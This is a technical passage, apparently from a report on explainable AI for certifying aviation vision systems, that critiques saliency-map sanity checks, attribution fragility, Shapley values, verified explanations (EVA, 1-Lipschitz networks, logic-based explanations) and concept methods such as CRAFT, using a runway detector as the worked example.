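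The effect also appears in full-size networks. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the positive-only variant of LRP gave nearly the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles Spaniel". Sixt and colleagues used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures, to compare the map for the correct class with the map for a random class over 200 images. The affected methods scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, LIME and occlusion do not have this problem because they either use the true gradient or treat the model as a black box. The Sobol and HSIC methods should also avoid it, since they treat the model as a black box too.

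Sixt and colleagues suggest three reasons why few people had noticed that the maps ignore the network's later layers. When a map looks unreasonable, people can easily blame the network instead. Standard test photographs usually show one kind of object, so people don't compare the maps for two classes. And in some applications, ignoring the later layers may not matter much. In brain scans, for example, small local details are enough to predict Alzheimer's disease.

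### The dispute over the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the result of the randomisation test depends on the task. If an image contains only a digit, a trained network uses the digit, and a random network also responds to it because there is nothing else in the image. The correct attribution maps for the two networks may then look alike, so the test could fail a method that works perfectly.

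Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks where the correct maps for a trained network and a random one should differ. In one task, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Both the gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both halves of the image for a random network. Since Guided Backpropagation also passed, Yona and Greenfeld concluded that this kind of test no longer gave a reason to prefer the gradient.

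These findings are compatible with those of Sixt and colleagues, because a method can depend on what the early layers have learned and still ignore the last layer. Yona and Greenfeld compared whole networks, with different weights in the early layers as well as the late ones. Their criticism does affect how to test a runway detector, though. A photograph filled by a single runway is a poor choice, because even a random network may respond to the most conspicuous object. A photograph with a runway on one side and a taxiway on the other would be more informative.

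Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the test for ranking methods. One of their arguments concerns SSIM, which contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the scores in two heatmap patches, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and so is SSIM. The test rewards low similarity, so a random number generator would get nearly the best possible score. Plain gradients look noisy, which may explain part of their good result.

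They also argue that a faithful map should sometimes stay similar, because randomising the upper layers preserves much of the network's behaviour. The strongest activations from the lower layers usually still dominate. If one group of units is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, the weaker group has at most about a 3 percent chance of contributing more than the stronger when random weights combine them. Some networks also have *skip connections*, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of such a network, ResNet-34, its outputs remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so a map that changed completely would have been wrong.

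They also found that the test and removal metrics give conflicting results. On 1,000 photographs, Guided Backpropagation and several kinds of LRP did much better than the gradient and Integrated Gradients at finding patches that lowered the network's score when blurred. (Several of the researchers had helped to invent LRP.) But this result doesn't show that Guided Backpropagation reflects the model. Edges in these photographs mostly belong to the object, so a method that marks edges will find patches that matter. Zheng and colleagues similarly link copying the input to scoring well on removal metrics.

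Binder and colleagues accept that changing a model's parameters and predictions should change its explanations. They recommend a yes-or-no check for whether randomisation has any effect, without treating a larger effect as better. That seems right for certification, where failing the check would be a good reason to reject a method but passing would be only weak evidence in its favour.

Other researchers have tried to repair the measurement. Hedström et al. (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, proposed two variants, which they developed further in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). One reduces the influence of noise by averaging over samples. The other avoids comparing heatmaps directly. As *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) writes it, the score is

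(complexity of the random network's map − complexity of the trained network's map) / complexity of the trained network's map

*REPEAT* (2024) treats a high positive value as good, since a randomised network should give a more disordered map than the trained one. An edge detector would score exactly 0 because its map is the same for both networks. Pure noise would also score about 0, so it no longer gets the best score. But because this variant randomises every layer at once, it could still pass a method that ignores only the last layer.

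The choice of similarity measure remains a problem. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes an image network that produces its own heatmaps. The maps from before and after full randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, where 1 means the same direction, so the explanation seemed not to depend on the weights. But the rank correlation between patches was negative, and the top tenth of the patches overlapped by 0.109, hardly more than the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps without negative values. For example, the maps (1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0) rank their regions in opposite orders but have a cosine similarity of 0.995. RISE has the same problem because its scores include the model's average output, even for regions that don't affect the output. *Playing the network backward* (2026) uses rank correlation and compares local edge directions. It leaves out SSIM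 because of Binder and colleagues' findings.

New methods can still fail the randomisation test. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) introduces SplitLRP, a variant of LRP, and reports that randomising the last three feed-forward layers of the VGG16 network barely changed SplitLRP's maps, with a rank correlation of about 1.00. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, still lists the test as a measure of fidelity, although passing it shows only that the map depends in some way on the weights.

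### Changing the map while keeping the prediction

Ghorbani and colleagues showed in 2017 that tiny changes to an image can alter the explanation of a model's prediction. They searched for changes that altered the heatmap as much as possible while the predicted class stayed the same. Both the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients were vulnerable.

A function with a small ripple shows how this is possible:

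f(x) = x + 0.01 × sin(1000x)

Suppose a model computes f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x). The sine term adds a ripple that moves the output by at most 0.01, but the ripple is so narrow that its slope reaches 10. The model's gradient is therefore 11 at x = 0 and −9 at x = 0.00314. Between these points the output changes by only 0.003, while the explanation changes from "strongly for" to "strongly against". Both gradients are correct, but they describe the model at a scale far smaller than any difference an engineer cares about.

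A clearer fault is that some attributions change when a constant is added to the input, even if the network is adjusted to keep its output the same. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) describes a test of this by Kindermans and colleagues. Suppose a model computes 2x and the input is 1. A second version of the software stores the same input as 11 and computes 2x − 20. Both output 2. The gradient is 2 in both versions, but the gradient multiplied by the input rises from 2 to 22. The Integrated Gradients attribution also rises to 22 if the baseline stays at 0, but it correctly stays at 2 if the baseline moves to 10. Some image programs store black as 0 and others as −1, so an applicant who changes the preprocessing has to change the baseline too.

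An explanation can also mislead because someone designed the model to produce misleading explanations. Slack and colleagues built a biased classifier whose bias LIME and SHAP failed to reveal, and Viering and colleagues changed Grad-CAM's explanations at will by slightly modifying the network's architecture. Sixt and colleagues mention both results. LIME and SHAP run the model on artificially altered inputs, and it may behave differently on those than on real ones.

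Practitioners know about this weakness. For *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 experts on AI and certification in the German-speaking countries. SHAP was commonly used because it is free and easy to apply, although the interviewees had heard of the criticism and doubted SHAP's reliability.

A SHAP map can misrepresent a detector even without deliberate deception, which is probably not the main worry in aviation. This can happen because training does not determine how a network treats the half-blacked-out photographs used to compute the map. An authority that wants to know whether a detector uses the taxiway should therefore not accept a SHAP map that gives the taxiway no weight as proof that the detector ignores it. The authority could ask for tests of the delivered detector on realistic images with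 and without taxiways.

### Questions that complete scores cannot answer

The failures so far concern particular methods or models. Bilodeau and colleagues proved a more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). It covers methods with two properties that many researchers consider desirable:

- The method is *complete*: the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its output (or average output) at the baseline.
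- The method is *linear*. For the proof, this matters when the model is a sum of separate functions of one feature each. A feature's score must then be the score it would get from its own function alone.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the family of possible models includes functions that bend differently near the input but have the same value there and the same average at the baseline. Neural networks easily satisfy this. Finally, the theorem assumes that the user has only the scores and cannot run the model again.

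With one feature the idea of the proof fits into a table. Let x be the brightness of the runway markings, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. Completeness leaves only one possible score, f(1) − f(0). Now take three models:

| Model | f(0) | f(1) | f(1.1) | Score of x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: x | 0 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| B: 4x up to 0.5, then 3 − 2x | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| C: 2x up to 0.5, then 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

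Making the markings slightly brighter raises the output of model A, lowers that of model B and does not change that of model C, but the score is 1 for all three. Suppose an engineer has to decide from the score whether brighter markings would raise a model's output, and answers "yes" with probability p. Because A and B have the same score, p is the same for both. The engineer is right about A with probability p and about B with probability 1 − p, so the average accuracy over the two models is 1/2, the same as tossing a coin.

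The argument extends to many features by linearity. If a model is a sum of one-feature functions, replacing A with B for one feature leaves all the scores unchanged but reverses that feature's local effect. Replacing A with C also leaves the scores unchanged, but it changes whether the feature has any local effect, which is close to the question of whether the detector depends on a spurious feature.

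The theorem describes the worst case in the family of models. It doesn't imply that trained networks usually look like model B, and scores may be a good guide for many of them. However, an applicant who relied on this would have to use evidence other than the scores to show that it holds for the detector.

Despite the theorem, a complete score does measure, by definition, how far the output at the input exceeds the output at the baseline. In the example, the engineer can conclude that completely black markings would lower the detector's score from 1 to 0. The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, which isn't complete. At x = 1, the gradient is 1 for model A, −2 for B and 0 for C. These values correctly describe the effect of a tiny change but could be badly wrong about a large one.

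Restricting the models also helps. If an engineer knows that the model is linear, the score determines its slope. Requiring a 1-Lipschitz network, as described in the previous section, is a weaker restriction. The output of such a network can't change by more than its input does, which rules out B and C because they are too steep between 0 and 0.5. A score of 1 over a distance of 1 forces the network to rise in a straight line from the baseline to the input, but a score of 0.5 would allow many shapes.

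The simplest way around this problem is to run the model at 1.1. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise recommend defining the question concretely, then answering it with repeated evaluations of the model. If engineers can replace the taxiway with grass in a thousand images and count the runways the detector no longer finds, they don't need a heatmap to measure how much it depends on the taxiway. A heatmap may still be useful earlier, before anyone has thought of the taxiway.

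### Filtering the noise from gradients

In *Saliency Strikes Back* (2024), Muzellec and colleagues looked for the origin of the noise in gradient heatmaps by comparing the spatial frequencies in different kinds of heatmap. Gradient maps contained much more high-frequency content, meaning rapid changes from one pixel to the next, than maps from black-box methods such as RISE. Much of this content seemed to come from *downsampling*, the steps in which a convolutional network reduces the size of its grids.

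Two common kinds of downsampling make the gradient uneven across neighbouring pixels. Max-pooling keeps the largest value in each small block and discards the others. If a block contains 0.50, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.50, the second value gets the whole gradient and the other three get zero, although all four are almost identical. A strided convolution moves its filter several pixels at a time. When a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time, it covers every second pixel twice and the pixels between them once. Even if all the filter's weights are 1, the gradient alternates between 2 and 1, which appears as fine stripes on the heatmap.

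Muzellec and colleagues remove the high frequencies with a filtering technique called FORGrad. They use fidelity metrics to tune the cut-off for each network architecture. The filter raised the fidelity scores of gradient methods enough to make them competitive with black-box methods, which need thousands of model calls. This is useful for an engineer who has to check heatmaps for a whole test set. Xplique includes FORGrad.

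But the filtered map is no longer the gradient. In the strided-filter example, the network gives every second pixel twice the weight, and filtering the map removes that true but unhelpful detail. Filtering may also remove details that matter. The painted markings on a distant runway can be only a pixel or two wide, so a map without its high frequencies may not distinguish them from the asphalt. And because the metrics determine the cut-off, a higher score on them is weak evidence that the map has improved in any other way, as with DeepFaith.

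The filter also can't add information that the original map lacked. If a map doesn't depend on the model's last layer, smoothing won't change that, and the three models in the table still have the same score. Filtering may even make a useless map more convincing, because removing fine detail turns random noise into soft blobs, and a blob on the runway looks like an explanation. Engineers should therefore repeat the randomisation test with the filter applied.

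### Defects, limits and misreadings

Only some of these failures are defects of a particular method. The positive-only variant of LRP gives nearly the same map for every class, and Guided Backpropagation doesn't respond to changes in the last layer, so careful reading of their maps can't correct the problem. An applicant who names a method under EASA's objective EXP-03 could randomise the detector's last layers and show that the order of the signed scores changes. EASA doesn't ask for this check, but it takes little time and would catch the worst cases.

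The impossibility theorem applies to every complete and linear method, so no new algorithm of that kind can overcome it. The engineer has to ask a narrower question, restrict the model or test the behaviour directly. Hidden bias is a broader limit, because any method that relies on unrealistic inputs can miss what the model does with realistic ones. Fragility under small changes is harder to classify as a limit of the method, because in the ripple example the method is correct and the model is jagged. The remedy there may be to train a smoother network.

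Many other failures come from misreading the attribution. Adebayo and colleagues warn of confirmation bias, in which a person who sees highlighted edges on the right object readily takes them for the reason behind the prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures to a choice that the user left unstated, such as the baseline or the kind of perturbation, and proposes that researchers report these choices. Reporting a black baseline, for example, would prevent a reader from taking the low score it causes on dark asphalt as proof that the network ignores the asphalt. The paper includes among these failures that of modified backpropagation rules on randomisation tests, but reporting helps much less there. A certification file could state that its heatmaps come from Guided Backpropagation, and they would still look the same if the detector's last layer were random.

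## Explanations with mathematical guarantees

Methods such as RISE and LIME test only a sample of the possible changes to an image, and an untested change might have altered the explanation. Researchers in Toulouse have therefore looked for explanations based on proofs. EVA computes bounds on a network's output over a whole region of images, 1-Lipschitz networks have such bounds built in, and logic-based explanations identify features that guarantee a prediction.

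### EVA

*Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2022) introduced EVA (Explaining using Verified Perturbation Analysis), which Fel calls the first attribution method with formal guarantees. The team included researchers from Airbus, SNCF and Thales Alenia Space.

EVA starts with a region B around the image. In the main experiments, B contains every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most ε. Verification software then computes lower and upper bounds on each class score that hold for every image in B.

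The simplest technique propagates intervals through the network. Suppose a unit computes max(0, a − b), where a lies between 0 and 1 and b between 0.5 and 1. Then a − b lies between −1 and 0.5, so the unit's output lies between 0 and 0.5. Repeating this layer by layer gives bounds on the final scores in one pass. These bounds always contain the true scores but are often too wide, because the calculation ignores that a and b may depend on the same pixels. Slower techniques track some of these dependencies.

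For an image of class c, EVA combines the bounds into an upper limit on how far another class could overtake c anywhere in B:

U(B) = highest upper bound among the other classes − lower bound of class c

If U(B) is zero or less, no image in B can make another class win. To score a part u of the image, EVA computes the limit again with u frozen at its original values:

EVA(u) = U(B) − U(B with u frozen)

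A part is important if freezing it makes the class much harder to change.

Suppose a detector's runway score is 2x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is the clarity of the markings and x₂ is the clarity of the taxiway. Its "no runway" score is always 2. Both features equal 1, and each may vary by up to 0.5.

| What may vary | Lowest runway score | Highest "no runway" score | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markings and taxiway | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
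| Taxiway only | 2.5 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Markings only | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Freezing the markings lowers U by 1 and freezing the taxiway lowers it by 0.5, which are their EVA scores.

Now let the "no runway" score be 1 + x₂. The taxiway adds the same amount to both scores, so it can't affect which is higher. But U is now 1 when both features vary and 0 when either is frozen, so the taxiway and the markings both score 1. This error arises even though every bound in the calculation is exact, because U combines the taxiway's highest value in one score with its lowest value in the other. Bounding the difference between the two scores directly would correctly give 1 for the markings and 0 for the taxiway here, but in a deep network the same kind of error also builds up between layers.

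EVA's guarantee therefore applies to the bounds, not the heatmap. Each importance score is the difference between two upper limits, so it can be too high or too low. Fel and colleagues prove that EVA ranks the pixels involved in the nearest *adversarial example* (the smallest change that alters the class) above all others, but the proof assumes that there is only one such example, that B just reaches it, and that the overlaps are exact.

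The experiments included Robustness-Sr, a metric that needs no baseline. It measures how much the top-ranked pixels must change, with all others fixed, to change the image's predicted class (lower is better). This is close to EVA's definition of importance, so the metric should favour EVA. For comparison, Fel and colleagues built a version of EVA that samples random changes instead of computing bounds.

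| Images | Method | Deletion ↓ | Insertion ↑ | μFidelity ↑ | Robustness-Sr ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | EVA | 0.089 | 0.736 | 0.428 | 0.069 |
| | EVA with sampling | 0.101 | 0.621 | 0.378 | 0.067 |
| | Gradient | 0.193 | 0.633 | 0.378 | 0.071 |
| CIFAR-10 | EVA | 0.164 | 0.290 | 0.352 | 0.025 |
| | EVA with sampling | 0.184 | 0.270 | 0.397 | 0.022 |
| | Gradient | 0.171 | 0.172 | −0.021 | 0.026 |

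EVA did well against the older methods, but the sampled version beat it on Robustness-Sr for both datasets and on μFidelity for CIFAR-10. The most consistent benefit of the bounds was speed, since sampling took more than ten times as long.

Fel and colleagues conclude that tighter bounds produce better explanations. On MNIST, the best combination of techniques cut the average U from 4.58 to 1.55 and raised μFidelity from 0.222 to 0.428. But one technique had tighter bounds (2.66) than the simplest method and did slightly worse on all four metrics. The average of 1.55 is well above zero, so the bounds often failed to rule out a change of class. This isn't surprising, because ε was 0.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the region around every picture includes a uniform grey image.

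EVA can also explain why the network did not choose another class. By allowing pixels only to brighten or only to darken, it shows where a stroke would have to appear or disappear for a 4 to become a 9.

The full calculation was too demanding for VGG16, a large ImageNet network. Fel and colleagues instead sampled changes to the image, recorded the lowest and highest activations in the second-to-last layer, and applied verified bounds only from that layer onward. This hybrid method loses the guarantee because samples can miss the true extremes. It had the best Insertion score of the 11 methods (0.289) but came third on μFidelity, with 0.048 against 0.154 for RISE.

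### Networks with a limited slope

In a 1-Lipschitz network, the limit on output changes is also a robustness certificate. If the sign of the output decides the class, an image with an output of 0.8 keeps its class under any change smaller than 0.8, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The certificate holds for any 1-Lipschitz network, even a badly trained one.

The limit alone doesn't tell an engineer what the gradient means. Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, therefore trained such networks with a loss from *optimal transport*, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. With class labels y = 1 and y = −1, the loss is

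average f over class −1 − average f over class 1 + λ × average of max(0, m − y·f(x))

The first two terms push the classes' average outputs apart. The last term, weighted by λ, penalises images on the wrong side of the decision boundary or within a margin m of it.

Minimising this loss is equivalent to solving a transport problem, which pairs images of one class with images of the other to keep the distances small overall. The slope limit means that the outputs for a pair can differ by at most the distance between the two images, and at the optimum they differ by exactly that distance. The output must then fall as steeply as the limit allows all the way from one image to the other, so the gradient lies along the straight line between them.

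Suppose a two-pixel runway image is at (3, 4) and its "no runway" partner is at (0, 0). The distance is 5, so the gradient at the runway image is (3/5, 4/5) = (0.6, 0.8). If the output there is 2.5, moving 2.5 against the gradient leads to (1.5, 2), which is on the decision boundary. No shorter change could reverse the decision. The step is also a *counterfactual explanation*, because it shows what would have to change for the network to give the other answer. The heatmap shows each pixel's part in that change.

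These results about the gradient assume that the network minimises the loss perfectly. The result about the boundary also assumes that the classes are separate and the margin is small enough. A trained network only approximates the optimum, so the meaning of its gradient is not guaranteed, although its certificate against small changes still is. The pairing minimises distances over the whole dataset, so an image's partner may not be the most similar image of the other class.

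The measured improvement was nevertheless clear. These figures are for plain gradient maps, with the ordinary network first and the optimal-transport network second:

| Dataset | μFidelity (random baseline) ↑ | Instability under noise ↓ | Accuracy, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | −0.001 / 0.156 | 0.91 / 0.59 | 88.5 / 88.6 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.080 / 0.091 | 0.69 / 0.58 | 98 / 96 |
| ImageNet | 0.004 / 0.240 | 0.74 / 0.60 | 75 / 67 |

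Instability here is 1 minus the rank correlation between the heatmaps of nearby images. Unlike in the ReCo experiments, both networks had the same number of layers and neurons, which makes the comparison fairer. Doubling the parameters to 50 million raised ImageNet accuracy to 70 percent.

Serrurier and colleagues describe the accuracy as comparable to that of ordinary networks, but this is too favorable for some tasks. In photographs of faces, their network detected 86 percent of the moustaches, compared with 47 percent for the ordinary network. However, it also wrongly detected a moustache on 24 percent of the faces without one, compared with 1 percent for the ordinary network.

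They also suggest that SmoothGrad is unnecessary for these networks because its maps are almost identical to the plain gradient's. On ImageNet, however, the distance between the two maps was almost as small for the ordinary network. The μFidelity scores in the optimal-transport network also differed widely, with 0.240 for the gradient and 0.001 for SmoothGrad.

A test on images with a known irrelevant area gives better support. Each image contained a digit and a meaningless block. Of the 5 percent of pixels that the gradient ranked highest, fewer than 1 percent fell in the block, compared with 42.5 percent for an ordinary network in earlier research. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples did equally well.

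On ImageNet, the heatmaps also matched the areas people considered important better than any other tested network's heatmaps did, with an alignment score of 0.54 against 0.33 for an ordinary ResNet50. Serrurier and colleagues take this as a sign that their networks rely less on spurious features. But the score measures plausibility, and optimal transport does not distinguish proper features from spurious ones. If almost every runway in the training data has a taxiway beside it, the smallest change from "runway" to "no runway" may include removing the taxiway. The gradient would correctly highlight the taxiway, which would at least help an engineer find the fault.

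### Explanations from logic

Logic-based explanations do not score features. They identify sets of features that determine the prediction. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, use two kinds:

- An *abductive explanation* is a set of features that guarantees the prediction when they keep their values, whatever values the others take. It must be irreducible, meaning that no feature can be left out.
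- A *contrastive explanation* is an irreducible set of features that can change the prediction when they vary and all the others stay fixed.

Their example is a classifier with three yes-or-no inputs, which could describe a simple runway detector. Let x₁ mean daylight, x₂ visible markings and x₃ visible runway lights. The detector reports a runway when

(x₁ and x₂) or (not x₁ and x₃)

so it uses the markings by day and the lights by night.

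Suppose all three inputs are 1, and the detector reports a runway. One abductive explanation is {x₁, x₂}, because daylight and markings are enough whether or not the lights are on. Another is {x₂, x₃}, because with markings and lights the time of day doesn't matter. The contrastive explanations are {x₂}, since losing the markings alone reverses the answer, and {x₁, x₃}, since darkness and unlit lights together do the same. Each abductive explanation is a minimal set that shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation, and vice versa.

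Suppose it is day, the markings are hidden and the lights are on, so the input is (1, 0, 1). The detector reports no runway. The only abductive explanation is {x₁, x₂}, and the contrastive explanations are {x₁} and {x₂}. The lights, x₃, appear in none of these explanations, so they are *irrelevant* to this prediction. A feature is *relevant* if it appears in at least one explanation.

To find an abductive explanation, a program starts with all features fixed and frees them one at a time. After each step, a solver checks whether the prediction can now change. If it can, the program fixes that feature again. When all three inputs are 1, freeing x₁ first leads to {x₂, x₃}, while freeing x₃ first leads to {x₁, x₂}. The order therefore determines which explanation a reviewer gets, so an applicant could choose the order that gives the more reassuring one.

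### Irrelevant features with high Shapley values

The detector's Shapley values at (1, 0, 1) are −1/4 for daylight, −3/8 for the markings and +1/8 for the lights, when all eight inputs are equally likely and the baseline is the detector's average output over them. The lights have a nonzero value although they are irrelevant in the logical sense.

Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, gives an example with a worse ranking. A regression tree has inputs x₁ and x₂, which are 0 or 1, and x₃, which is 0, 1 or 2:

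- If x₁ = 1, the output is 1/2.
- If x₁ = 0 and x₃ is 0 or 2, the output is 0.
- If x₁ = 0 and x₃ = 1, the output is 9/2 when x₂ = 0 and 9/4 when x₂ = 1.

At (1, 1, 2) the output is 1/2, and x₁ = 1 alone guarantees it. Feature x₁ is the only relevant one, but its exact Shapley value is 0, compared with −0.0625 for x₂ and −0.25 for x₃. Learning that x₁ = 1 lowers the expected output from 13/16 to 1/2 when no other value is known, but raises it from 1/4 to 1/2 when x₃ = 2 is already known. The effects of x₁ average to zero over all the orders in which the features can be revealed.

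Marques-Silva's published example contains a small error. It treats outputs as equivalent if they differ by no more than 1/2, which would make 0 equivalent to 1/2 and x₃ relevant. The example works as described with a smaller tolerance. Even with the published tolerance, x₂ is irrelevant but still has a larger absolute score than x₁.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) lists five problems with Shapley values. In the worst, an irrelevant feature gets the highest score. Such problems occur even in Boolean functions of up to four variables.

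The criticism depends on the premise in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) that a feature should have no importance if it can't appear in any logical explanation. A defender of Shapley values can reject this premise because a Shapley value measures how learning a feature's value shifts the expected output, whereas an abductive explanation identifies what guarantees the prediction. Visible lights, for example, do make a runway report more likely when the time of day is unknown. A defender can also object to treating all inputs as equally likely, since a realistic distribution would give different Shapley values.

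This reply justifies the mathematics but not the usual interpretation of the scores. An engineer who saw a score of zero for x₁ would probably conclude that it had no influence on the output, even though x₁ alone determines the output. One remedy is to keep the Shapley formula but change the value given to each set of features, so that a set counts as 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. The tree's features then score 1, 0 and 0. Marques-Silva reports that several researchers have proposed importance scores based on abductive explanations.

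The reply doesn't address a more practical objection. Huang and Marques-Silva compared exact Shapley values with the SHAP tool's approximations, and the two almost never ranked the features in the same order.

### Cost and size

The optimal-transport network takes the least computation of the three to explain, since a heatmap requires only one backward pass, but training it takes three to six times as long as training an ordinary network.

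EVA needs one bound calculation for the whole image and one for each part, for a total of 145 on the 12 × 12 grid used in the experiments. The largest network that kept the full guarantee had three convolutional layers and reached 75 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The hybrid version used for VGG16 took about 65 seconds per image, compared with 12 seconds for RISE.

The time needed to compute a logic-based explanation depends on the model. Decision trees are fast to explain, while random forests are hard in theory, though modern solvers can usually handle them. Marques-Silva wrote in 2024 that medium and large neural networks had been a challenge since 2019. If the guarantee is required only within a certain distance of the input, standard robustness tools can answer each query, and he reports that this has made explanations feasible for much more complex networks. The number of queries is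 still roughly the number of features, and a 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels. Verification tools have been improving quickly, so the limits on both EVA and logic-based explanations have probably eased since.

A logical explanation may also contain more features than a person can take in. Probabilistic explanations are shorter because they accept a small chance that the prediction changes. Other explanations allow a feature to have a set of values, such as "x₃ is 0 or 2", so that one rule covers more inputs. Shortening explanations helps even with decision trees, because the path to an answer can include many questions that the answer doesn't depend on. If the path were used as a set of software requirements, as the DEEL white paper suggested, some of the requirements would be redundant.

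### From a region to operating conditions

A runway detector's operational design domain might include fog, worn markings and hundreds of airfields, which EVA's region represents poorly. Shifting the edge of a white marking by one pixel can change a pixel's value from nearly 0 to nearly 1. Even with ε = 0.5, the region would therefore exclude the camera's next frame, although it would include a uniform grey image.

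The certificate of a 1-Lipschitz network has a similar limit. Suppose a taxiway covers 2,000 pixels, and replacing it with grass changes each of them by 0.3. The change has a length of 0.3 × √2000, or about 13.4. An output of 0.8 gives no guarantee for a change that large, so the certificate can't show whether the detector depends on the taxiway.

An abductive explanation guarantees that the predicted class stays the same for every possible value of the free features, but only if each fixed feature keeps its exact value. If the features are pixels, the next photograph will almost certainly differ in some of the fixed ones, so the guarantee does not apply to it. The guarantee also has to cover free-pixel values that no camera would record, which can make the explanation longer than it needs to be.

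Marques-Silva describes a remedy, which is to infer constraints on realistic inputs and consider only inputs that satisfy them. For the day-and-night detector, one such constraint could be that the lights are always visible at night. Under this constraint, when all three inputs are 1, the markings alone guarantee that the detector reports a runway, so the explanation shrinks from two features to one. But if the lights fail one night, the detector misses a runway with visible markings, despite the guarantee. The guarantee is only as reliable as the constraint, and nobody can write down all such constraints for camera images.

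Marques-Silva also reports that robustness can be decided around a given input but not over the whole input space, so engineers can check it only around the test cases they choose. An applicant who computed bounds around each of 10,000 runway photographs would still need other evidence that the photographs represent the conditions in which the aircraft will fly.

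## Concept-based explanations and their tests

A heatmap can show which part of an image a network relied on without showing what the network detected there. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon, which a ResNet50 classified as a shovel. An ordinary heatmap doesn't explain the mistake, but the CRAFT method traced it to two concepts, "dirt" and "ski pants". Both are common in the training photographs of shovels, which often show people clearing snow in ski pants.

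A heatmap for the runway detector has the same gap, which concept-based methods try to fill from the network's activations.

### Concepts chosen by a person

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim et al., 2017) introduced the *concept activation vector* (CAV), a direction in the activations of one layer that represents a concept. To find a CAV, an analyst collects images that show the concept, such as close-ups of runway markings, and a second set of random images. The analyst runs both sets through the network and trains a linear classifier to tell their activations apart. The CAV is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary.

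Testing with CAVs, or TCAV, measures whether a small step in that direction would raise the score of a class:

sensitivity = (gradient of the class score with respect to the activations) · CAV

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which the sensitivity is positive. Suppose a layer has two units and the CAV for markings is (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient for one image is (2, −1), the sensitivity is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so the image counts. If the gradient for another is (1, −1), the sensitivity is −0.2 and the image doesn't count. If 90 of 100 runway images count, the TCAV score is 0.9. The score depends only on the sign of each sensitivity, so a sensitivity of 0.001 counts as much as one of 10.

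The concept doesn't have to be one of the network's labels. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of testing whether the concept "woman" affects the score for "doctor". But someone has to think of the concept and find pictures of it. TCAV could measure how much the runway detector depends on taxiways, but only after an engineer suspected that it did. The CAV's direction also depends on the pictures. If all the close-ups of markings come from sunny airfields, the CAV may partly represent sunshine.

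ACE, a method by Ghorbani and colleagues, removes the need for hand-picked examples by cutting images into segments and grouping the segments by their activations. It has to fill the area around each segment with a baseline, which may distort the activations. Zhang and colleagues instead factorised the network's feature maps, but their method treats grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom as separate concepts.

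### CRAFT, step by step

CRAFT, which Fel and his co-authors developed within DEEL, was meant to avoid both problems. It extracts concepts in four steps:

1. Collect the images that the network assigns to a class, whether or not their labels agree. The aim is to explain the network, including its mistakes.
2. Cut random crops from these images and enlarge them to the network's input size. Many modern networks see crops during training, so crops are less unfamiliar to them than segments on a grey background.
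3. Run the crops through the network up to a chosen layer and average each feature map over all positions, so that it no longer matters where in the crop something appears. The result is a table A with one row per crop and one column per unit. CRAFT needs a layer whose activations are never negative.
4. Split A into two smaller tables, A ≈ UWᵀ, that contain no negative numbers. Each column of W is a concept, and each row of U records how much of every concept a crop contains. This is *non-negative matrix factorisation*, or NMF. The experiments used 25 concepts.

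A layer with three units might have two concepts, "markings" = (2, 0, 1) and "edges" = (0, 1, 1). A crop with activations (4, 1, 3) then contains two parts markings and one part edges, since 2 × (2, 0, 1) + 1 × (0, 1, 1) = (4, 1, 3). Because the factorisation uses no negative numbers, concepts can add up but never cancel, so each crop can be read as a list of parts. An engineer, not the factorisation, supplies the labels "markings" and "edges" by looking at the crops with the most of each concept and deciding what they have in common.

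Some concepts are mixtures, because a classifier's later layers tend to merge everything that belongs to one class. CRAFT's "recursive" step splits an unclear concept into sub-concepts by taking the 10 percent of crops where it is strongest and factorising their activations again at an earlier layer.

CRAFT then measures each concept's importance with the total Sobol index described earlier, applied to concepts instead of image regions. Random masks scale the concept values in U toward a baseline of zero, and the rest of the network computes its output from the altered activations.

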